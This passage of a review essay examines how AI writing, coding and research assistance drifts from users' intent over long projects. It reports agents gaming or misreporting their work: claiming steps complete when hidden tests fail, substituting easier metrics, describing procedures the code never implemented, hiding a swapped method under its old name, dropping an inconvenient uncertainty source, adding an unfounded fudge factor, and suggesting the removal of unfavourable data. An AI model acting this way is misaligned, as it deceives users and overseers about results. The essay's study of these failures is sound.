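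Each model then paraphrased its own output until it had produced five versions. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the share of altered sentences stayed roughly level after that. In radiology, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain in the first version and 40% by the fifth, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty as the scientific findings, so the models had more to remove, but Belem and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause.

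The levelling off in science may be partly an effect of the measure, which counts how many sentences differ in certainty from the original but not how much they differ. If the first paraphrase turns "may cause" into "probably causes" and the third turns that into "causes", it still counts as one changed sentence.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku, but the two were almost equal on radiology paraphrases, at 27% and 29%. As a rough comparison, Belem and colleagues found a change in 24% of news versions written by people. Reducing randomness had helped with translation, but here models changed certainty more often when they always chose the most likely next word.

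Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the same level of certainty only reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The models then strengthened claims about as often as they weakened them. This removes the bias from the average, but a document with stronger claims in one paragraph and weaker claims in the next still departs from what its author meant.

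### How AI revision differs from human revision

Any revision changes a text, so the useful comparison is between the AI's edits and those the author would have made. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from general improvement to correcting only the grammar.

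The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a scale that starts at 0 for identical word use, most human revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48 and GPT-5 mini's were higher.

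Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a large shift does not prove that the argument has changed. The examples are clearer evidence. One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition under which America would be ready. Abdulhai and colleagues describe such changes as frequent but do not count them.

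In a long project, the common direction of the changes matters more than the size of any one change. Revisions that all push a text the same way add up, rather than partly cancelling out, until the text reaches the kind of prose the model tends to produce. Further revisions may then change little, which would fit the attractors in the earlier experiments. A chapter that has stopped changing could therefore be far from what its author meant. This is an inference, since Abdulhai and colleagues tested only one revision per essay.

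Two studies of personal writing suggest that AI edits remove some of what makes the writing recognisable as the author's. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared general revision of personal narratives with neutral rewriting and with instructions to preserve the author's voice. The instructions to preserve voice made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. They stopped the model from adding flourishes more effectively than they stopped it from removing contractions and first-person words. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tested whether software could still identify the author of a message after an AI had rewritten it. Identification became much harder for messages between people, but remained largely possible for writing organised by topic, where the subject matter reveals the author. The study did not test whether friends or colleagues would still recognise the writer.

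### Whether authors notice, and whether they mind

People can notice that their writing has lost some of their voice and still be satisfied with it. In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but were just as satisfied with the result. The heavy users' essays were also 69% more likely to take a neutral position.

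It is uncertain whether the AI caused this neutrality. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The study also did not record what each person thought before starting, so it cannot show how far an essay moved from its author's view.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had a better basis for comparison in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI version until it expressed their opinion, and then chose between it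 and their own. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

These readers rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when reading the AI versions. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry. The changes were roughly half as large when the model rewrote a complete paragraph as when it had only the rating, so authors who supply a full draft keep more control, but not all of it.

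Writers edited the AI's version in only 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%. About half the time they preferred it, they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet when the researchers asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, the average answer was 35 out of 100. There was therefore little divergence according to the writers' judgement of the result, but some according to the preferences they stated separately.

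In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some received a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than the others and were just as likely to prefer the AI version. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the AI's text, and that writers may be tolerating more extreme opinions in return for clearer prose. However, the warning was general and did not tell writers whether the paragraph in front of them overstated their own view, or how strangers would read it. The result is good evidence that writers accept such text, but weaker evidence that they recognise what has changed.

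Removing the unwelcome change while keeping the welcome ones was also hard. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not make the paragraphs seem less extreme. Generating several versions and selecting one with a model trained on readers' ratings did reduce the distortion, but writers were then less willing to accept the text.

These writers had written their own paragraph minutes earlier and could compare it with the AI's version. Someone in the sixth week of revising a memoir with AI is more likely to compare the latest version with last week's, which the AI had already revised. None of these studies followed a text long enough to show whether its author would still notice the difference from the original.

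## What happens to software that an agent keeps extending?

Software is easier to check than a memoir because a test written for a requirement in week 1 can run again in week 6. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) used such tests to follow programs that agents extended several times. It also measured how the code's structure changed.

### Agents extending their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and its own code so far, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only how the program should behave, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on that choice later. Hidden tests check the new requirements and all the earlier ones.

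One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version will have to rework it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

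None of the 15 models tested passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. That standard is strict, because one missed edge case fails a checkpoint and the specifications leave some edge cases for the agent to infer. Counting only the tests of core functions, GPT 5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints.

GPT 5.5 met all the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, or about 55. The program also passed every earlier test at only 29 of these. At the other 26 or so, the program would have done everything a user had just asked for but failed something they had asked for earlier. The scores do not show whether the latest change broke the older feature or the feature had never worked.

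These projects involve much less than six weeks of work. Each has three to eight checkpoints, and GPT 5.5 took about six minutes per checkpoint.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two ways in which code can become harder to work with. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop typically adds 1. A function with complexity C and L lines of code has this mass:

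mass = C × √L

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with C > 10 / mass of all functions

In one agent's search tool, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint, with separate branches for each kind of search rule. If its complexity were 30, its mass would be 30 × √117, or about 324. If the program also had 20 other functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, those would have a total mass of 320. The large function would then hold about half the program's mass, so the erosion would be 0.50. Splitting it into several functions with complexities of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero, even if the program still made the same decisions.

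Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern / all lines

A set of 137 rules identifies the wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both duplicated and wasteful counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 Python projects from GitHub that the researchers also measured. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33 for erosion, so popularity does not explain that difference.

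The comparison of growth rates is less convincing. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint in the agents' code and by 0.005 per saved version sampled from the GitHub projects. But agents changed a large part of their small programs at every checkpoint, while one change to a mature project usually affects only a small part of it. The two rates therefore cover different amounts of work.

Instructions to write clean code made the initial code cleaner but generally did not slow its decline. With a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. An exception to the decline was GPT 5.4, whose code became cleaner over the run with this prompt.

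Feedback during the work was more effective. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested four newer, mostly small models on 35 of the same problems. After each change, some agents received a general reminder to keep functions simple, while others also received a list of the functions they had just changed that had a complexity above 6. GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with the reminder alone and almost zero when the list was added. The list mattered much less for Claude Haiku 5.5, whose erosion was only 0.05 with the reminder alone.

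Much of this improvement came from splitting functions. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into their callers, at most 18% of the difference in erosion remained for the three models with the largest improvements. The code had still become somewhat simpler, with 14% to 21% less branching in total.

### Does poor structure make later work fail?

The cleaner code in this experiment did not pass detectably more hidden tests. When agents received a combined report on complexity and untested lines, their pass rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone (95% confidence interval from 3.6 lower to 0.1 higher). Chapados and colleagues expect cleaner structure to matter more in larger programs, which is plausible, but these projects were too short to test it.

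The original SlopCodeBench runs gave similar results. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, with a correlation of 0.17, but the number of lines of code had a correlation of 0.50, as larger programs cost more to extend regardless of their structure.

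*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of code structure more directly by comparing six pairs of projects that differed in how clean their code was. Over 33 tasks, agents were no more likely to finish in the cleaner code, but they did less work to get there. Structure therefore seems to affect how much effort later changes take more than whether they succeed, at least in projects of this size.

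### Starting from an agent's code or a developer's

In all these projects, an agent may fail a later request because the request is hard or because the code it inherited is faulty. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by having agents attempt the same request from two starting points. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from code containing its own earlier changes and once from code containing the project developers' changes. The instructions, model and hidden tests are the same both times.

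Across five coding systems and two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when the program also had to pass all earlier tests. On the first change, where both runs begin with identical code, success rates differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

The table shows how often the finished program passed both the new tests and all the earlier ones.

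| State of the agent's own code before the task | Number of tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The entire disadvantage comes from the 68% of cases in which the agent's code already failed an earlier test. This is partly true by definition, because an agent that leaves an old failure in place cannot succeed by this standard. But in these cases agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often.

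In one example, an agent had to let a program accept a block of text as input. Its code removed the line endings when splitting the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept text in another part of the program, and the agent reused the faulty method. When it started that task from the developers' code instead of its own, it used a method that kept the line endings, and passed.

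The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. After excluding tasks that earlier changes had already completed, Pan and colleagues estimated that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

The agents could not see the hidden tests, and nobody told them what had failed. A user would notice some of these failures and report them. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, for instance, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous request. The 1.9% success rate therefore applies to agents that had to find old faults on their own.

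### Faults that earlier tests miss

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* that agent-written code can have a disadvantage even when it passes a project's existing tests. Their method, CodeThread, removes the contents of some functions from a real project and has an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed those tests. The agent then worked on a real request from the project's history, starting from either the rewritten functions or the human originals.

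Agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each ran once per task and starting point, and some comparisons included only 16 tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain.

To look for causes, Patel and colleagues analysed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. Changes in how the code handled errors or invalid input predicted which one, while the complexity and length of the inherited code did not. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the original reported an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. These changes explain only some of the failures.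 A language model judged that the changed behaviour was still present and related to the failed test in about a fifth of the failures it examined.

The two studies disagree on whether code that passes its tests still puts the next agent at a disadvantage, possibly because CodeThread has the agent rewrite functions closely connected to the next request, so small differences in behaviour are more likely to matter. Both find that conventional measures of structure do not explain why agents fail on inherited code, and that unwanted behaviour is a better explanation, whether or not a test has already revealed it.

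SWE-Maintain also describes a fault that tests missed at first. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent replaced them only in the function the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for this request and the next one. Code the developers added later relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

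### Longer tasks and newer models

Most of these requests were small. The developers' own solutions in SWE-Maintain changed a median of 17 lines. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on much larger requests, each with a time limit of two to four hours. Its 69 tasks have 5 to 15 steps each, and every step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps but completing every step of a task in only 18.5% of runs. On 38 of the tasks, none of the nine models ever completed every step. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of steps that followed a failure. Inherited faults probably explain some of this gap, but difficult tasks also tend to produce several failures in a row. Zeng and colleagues did not run the steps starting from correct code, which would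 have separated these two causes.

The hardest tasks required agents to build a system and then update it as its official specification changed. Agents completed 2.9% of these, compared with 15.0% of tasks that required making existing software faster. In one, the agent writes a program that runs Lua code, then updates it to follow Lua 5.3's new rules for whole numbers while preserving everything that didn't change in that version. This resembles a user replacing some requirements and keeping others. But these tasks also require building a large system from scratch first, so the low success rate cannot be attributed to the changes alone.

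Users would often have had little warning of failure. When agents reported that a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the hidden tests still failed 57% of the time overall and 26% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents rarely ran out of time and usually stopped once the visible tests or their own tests passed. An agent that has misread the specification is likely to write tests that confirm the misreading. In one task, a program for laying out web pages passed every visible test but sized some elements wrongly. Only two visible tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden ones.

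### A compiler built over two weeks

The longest project described here is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic had 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) reports that they produced about 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. From one session to the next, the agents relied on the code, progress notes and test results.

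The project had an unusually reliable reference for what the software should do, because standard test suites and GCC, an established C compiler, already existed. When the agents got stuck on compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and repeating the process with fewer of them narrowed down the source of the fault.

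Even so, new features frequently broke old ones towards the end. Carlini then ran tests automatically on every change and enforced them more strictly. This helped the agents check their work, but Carlini still lists frequent breakage of existing features among the finished compiler's limitations. Carlini doesn't report how many of these failures occurred, so readers can't tell from the account how fast they accumulated.

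The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux and passed 99% of most test suites. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the result looks less complete when compared with Carlini's original brief, which was for an optimising compiler with no dependencies. The code it produced ran less efficiently than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and it still called GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Most test suites check whether compiled programs give the right results, so a compiler can score highly despite both shortfalls.

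### Which measures concern intent?

Tests of earlier requirements are the most direct measure of intent in these studies, provided the user still wants the behaviour being tested. In the budgeting app, an agent that switched from monthly to weekly budgets as asked would fail a leftover test for monthly ones. Pan and colleagues retired a test when a later change deliberately replaced the behaviour it checked. Someone working with an agent for weeks would have to do the same whenever the intent record changes, and write tests for the new requirements.

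Erosion, verbosity and program size mainly indicate how hard the code will be to change later. They can rise while the app does everything the user wants, or fall after a tidy-up even though the weekly budgets are still missing. They become relevant to the user's intent if the user has asked for code that a colleague can easily maintain, or has specified a particular design. Checking code against an intended design requires other methods, which a later section covers.

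## Does AI-assisted research stay with the question and plan it began with?

A developer can write a test for a weekly budget, but a researcher cannot write one for the right answer to an open question. The researcher can still write down the question, the hypothesis (the answer they expect), the method and the data before the work starts. The project can depart from any of these, and the claim in the final report can differ from what the project did.

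Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether pupils sleep longer when school starts later. The agent cannot open the pupils' sleep-tracker files, so it uses a questionnaire instead.

| | Plan | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do pupils sleep longer after their school moves its start from 8:00 to 9:00? | Do pupils at schools that start at 9:00 say they sleep longer than pupils elsewhere? |
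| Hypothesis | They gain at least 20 minutes | They report more sleep |
| Method | Compare the same pupils before and after the change | Compare pupils at different schools in one week |
| Data | Sleep trackers | Questionnaire |
| Claim | The change does or does not add 20 minutes | "A later start gives pupils 25 more minutes of sleep" |

The 25-minute figure doesn't answer the researcher's question, even if the report is well written and its arithmetic is correct. Pupils at the schools that start later may also have shorter journeys, and they may misjudge how long they sleep. Someone who reads only the report can't tell that the plan was to use sleep trackers.

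### Four autonomous attempts

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers with as little human help as possible. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas and plans, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers. Three attempts failed, and one of the main causes each time was "implementation drift", in which the agent fell back on a simpler, more familiar method when it ran into technical difficulties.

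One plan was to train a tree search, which compares many possible sequences of actions, together with a model that predicts their uncertain outcomes. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search with actor-critic learning, a standard method, but the program kept the tree search's name. An evaluation agent flagged the name as misleading and recommended documenting the change. The experiment would have shown little anyway, because the test was so easy that both the new method and its rival scored almost perfectly.

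The successful project also departed from its plan, but openly. Its original hypothesis was that inconsistent answers from a chatbot would reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safety training. When the first test failed, the agents changed the question to why the method fails and replaced the five hypotheses with seven new ones. The finished paper states the original idea and reports that the method missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. However, the first new hypothesis concerned the same prompts as the failed test, so confirming it was not independent evidence.

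These cases show how departures happen but not how often, because Trehan and Chopra did not count them systematically. The models are also now more than a year old.

### Comparing plans, code and papers

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, counted departures in 800 runs. Eight combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each attempted 100 tasks based on published research. The agent received a summary of earlier work and an unresolved problem, then planned and carried out a study alone. A judging agent compared its report with the code, data and logs:

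- in 72.1% of runs, the report described a procedure that the code did not implement;
- in 68.1%, the agent replaced the measure the task required with one it could do well on;
- in 52.5%, the experiment did not test the stated hypothesis.

In one task, the agent had to learn from examples how to solve certain equations. For one equation, it found the exact solution in the accompanying documentation and submitted that without reading the examples. The error was almost zero, but the result doesn't show whether a program can learn the solution from data.

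Experts had also labelled 50 of the runs. They agreed with about 85% of the problems that the judging agent reported, and the agent found about 81% of the problems they had labelled. Fei and colleagues don't give these figures for each type of problem, so the three percentages above are approximate.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a more lenient standard. They examined 15 papers from each of five research systems, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. Paper and code matched in 3 of the 15 papers from AutoResearchClaw, 5 from DeepScientist, 12 from AI-Researcher and 14 from ScientistOne, their own system. They advise leaving the fifth system out of this comparison because the tasks did not suit its design.

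AutoResearchClaw did worst because the agent that writes its papers cannot see how the code works. ScientistOne checks claims against the code and logs before it finishes a paper. Its best programs also beat the human experts' solutions on all five tasks, so accurate reporting did not prevent good results.

A paper can match its code even if both have departed from the plan. If ScientistOne ran the sleep study with a questionnaire, an accurate paper would say so but would not answer the researcher's question. Detecting this also requires comparing the code with the plan.

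In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published machine-learning experiments and compared each run with the original paper, which served as the plan. Of 30 runs, 13 followed the plan without shortcuts. Sixteen stopped before completing the planned experiments, six changed the setup without reporting it and five replaced the core method, with some runs counted more than once. In one run, the component that writes answers for a question-answering system failed to compile. The agent replaced it with a lookup of exact matches and still obtained the expected score. In four runs, the agent worked on such a small scale that the original paper's conclusion reversed.

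Missing records often make it impossible to compare AI-assisted research with its original plan. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether four research systems had run the designs they said produced their results. For three existing systems, they confirmed a mismatch in only 2 of 114 claims, but could not check another 86 because the records were insufficient. For XCIENTIST, their own system, they confirmed a mismatch in 1 of 122 claims and could not check 7.

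These low counts are consistent with the 72.1% that Fei and colleagues found, because that is the share of runs with at least one mismatch, and a single run can make many claims. A claim can also be true even if its record is missing. The audit could not check 172 claims, across all types, from the three existing systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence and labelled 113 of them supported and 34 mismatched, leaving 25 unresolved. These labels are uncertain, since human reviewers changed 6 of the 20 they examined.

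### Two physicists working with Claude

Two accounts describe projects closer to weeks of collaboration, and both projects succeeded. In *vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 for two weeks on a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. The plan had 102 tasks. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. It also kept returning to textbook conventions after Schwartz had made it write down different ones.

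When Schwartz asked for a graph showing three sources of uncertainty, Claude left one out because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Discovering this convinced Schwartz that every step needed checking. More than 110 drafts led to a paper with a new theorem, which Schwartz considers a valuable contribution that would normally have taken a year.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how a physicist and Claude Code built software that predicts how galaxies cluster, in 57 sessions over 12 working days. An established program provided the correct outputs to compare against. Of 15 documented problems, Claude Code solved ten alone and two with help, while three required the physicist's judgement. The finished software agrees with the established program to within about 1%.

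The longest delay came when the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that wrongly treated a certain damping effect as equal in all directions. A general request to reconsider the design made no difference. Once Nguyen explained the directional effect, the agent rebuilt the code in one session. A measure that rewarded keeping to the first design would have scored those 33 sessions well.

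The agent also broke the spirit of a written rule against "fudge factors", which are numbers chosen only to make a test pass. It multiplied one term by 0.27, which brought every output within tolerance but had no basis in the theory. The software would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. Nguyen caught the problem in the same session.

Both accounts come from experts who could check the results, and neither includes a count of the planned steps the agent changed. They are good evidence that close supervision can bring a project back to its purpose, but they provide little evidence about users who know less about the subject.

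### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

Researchers can also depart from a plan by trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable, known as p-hacking. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent analyses have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Agents make extra analyses easy to run, but models differ in how they use them. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), researchers asked agents to find the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known economics study. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis.

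Instructions can greatly change an AI agent's conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), one coding agent supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under normal instructions, and in 18 of 20 when the researchers told it to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to the hypothesis. The number of conclusions that quoted a decision rule fixed in advance fell from ten to two.

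Sometimes the user wants to depart from the original plan. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked for a valid reason to remove a date that spoiled their result, and in some sessions the agent recommended removing unfavourable days. Removing them gives users the result they want at the time, but not the reliable answer the test was meant to provide.

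### Preregistration and the COMPare audit

Preregistration means filing a dated plan of a study's hypothesis, measurements and analysis before collecting data. The plan makes p-hacking easier to detect and gives auditors a fixed reference for counting departures.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) used such plans to audit all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Each plan lists in advance the outcomes the trial will measure, such as pain after six weeks. The primary outcomes are the main test of the treatment, and the rest are secondary. The auditors took each list from the trial's protocol or, if none was available, from a public registry, then looked for every outcome in the published report.

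The trial reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without disclosing the additions. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. People ran these trials years before research agents existed, so undisclosed departures from a plan are not unique to AI. The audits of AI-written papers described above have no human comparison group, so they can't show whether agents depart from plans more often than people do.

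Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. They did not judge the reasons for changes, since there are often good ones. They also disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own plan. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

### Auditing an AI-assisted project

For the sleep study, the researcher would save a dated plan where the agent cannot edit it. An auditor would later check the code, the logs and the report for each item in the plan. Suppose the plan has 12 items and the agent carries out seven as written. It changes two more after the researcher approves a dated note explaining why. Without telling anyone, it replaces the trackers, abandons the before-and-after comparison and drops the 20-minute threshold. It also adds four analyses, and the report describes only one of them as unplanned.

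The rate of undisclosed departures is 3/12, or 25%, and three of the four additions are undisclosed. The two approved changes should be counted separately, because combining them with the undisclosed departures would give 5/12, or 42%, and penalise the project for revisions the researcher had good reason to make.

Notes on changes are most useful if they record whether anyone had already seen the results. For example, excluding pupils who were ill is easier to justify before the analysis than after a disappointing result. Two recent studies disclose their changes. *Scientific Agents* (2026) lists its departures from a plan file, including a delay in repeat runs because charges were twice the estimate. *Frontier Lag* (2026) keeps a register of dated changes and reports that its data lacked two planned variables.

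An audit of an AI-assisted project can be stricter than COMPare, which compared plans only with published reports. If the data are reported as coming from trackers but the code loads questionnaire responses, an auditor with access to the code can see the contradiction. But code alone may not show which version produced the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of the work it surveyed disclosed code, but only 38% disclosed the random seeds and execution records. Reviewing only the final text is an even weaker check. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different prior beliefs searched different sets of analyses, and many of their reports passed methodological review.

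The comparison can also happen before the work is done. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system in which a separate agent checks each execution plan against the original proposal, because agents may add experiments or change the criteria for success.

None of these studies counts disclosed and undisclosed departures across a group of AI-assisted projects lasting weeks, so the typical rate is unknown. The count also gives every item the same weight, as the Jaccard distance does. A disclosed change can still be unsound. If the researcher approves the questionnaire, the replacement is no longer an undisclosed departure, but the study still can't show whether moving the start time makes pupils sleep longer. The researcher then has to decide whether they want to study the question it can answer.

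## Why do agents lose track of instructions and of changes to them?

The agent in the sleep study departed from its plan because it could not open the tracker files. Agents also depart from plans they could have followed, because an instruction no longer affects what they do. Compaction may have removed the instruction from the context window, or it may still be there but have less influence than newer text. If the user has changed their mind, the agent also has to work out which of several conflicting messages still applies.

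### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In 2025, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models' average scores fell from about 90% when one message contained the complete instructions to about 65% when the same instructions arrived over several turns. Models often answered before they had all the instructions, then kept building on that early answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2026 reply, attributes the drop to misread intent rather than a lack of ability. In these tests, the user's wishes never changed and every instruction stayed in the context window, neither of which is likely over several weeks.

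### What compaction removes

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 listed the 269 specific instructions that users had given and that still applied, then checked whether an agent that saw only the next summary would still know about each one. It found that about 19% had been lost. A second, stricter model, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the loss at 24.5%.

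Summaries dropped some kinds of instruction far more often than others. They dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, such as "show a warning when a budget is exceeded", but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as "stop for my review after each stage", and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as "don't touch the bank import".

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover many product features, such as the budget warning, from the code, but nothing in the code shows that the user wanted the bank import left alone. Unless the user has saved that instruction in a file, it exists only in the conversation.

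A long session can go through several compactions. If each one preserved 81% of the remaining instructions, about 35% would survive five compactions (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35). With the stricter judge's figure of 75.5%, about 25% would survive (0.755⁵ ≈ 0.25). Real losses may differ, because this calculation assumes that every instruction is equally likely to be lost at every compaction.

Some instructions are more likely to be lost than others. At the rates above, about 73% of the product features would survive five compactions, compared with 11% of the instructions about how to work. The overall rate of loss therefore falls as the instructions most at risk disappear, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks.

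An instruction that has survived one summary may also be more likely to survive the next. Salle and colleagues followed repeated compactions on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has six hours to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The tenth summary therefore still contained 1.07 rules on average, but would have contained fewer than 0.1 if every compaction had removed the same share as the first. The averages for later summaries cover fewer runs and a different mix of models, so this comparison is rough.

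GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT models went through more compactions, which may explain part of the gap. All three models had received a prompt to keep "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

In a real project, the user can also restore a lost instruction by repeating it or by saving it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Nobody did this in ProgramBench, so a rule that dropped out of one summary was unlikely to reappear in the next.

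### Does a missing instruction change what the agent does?

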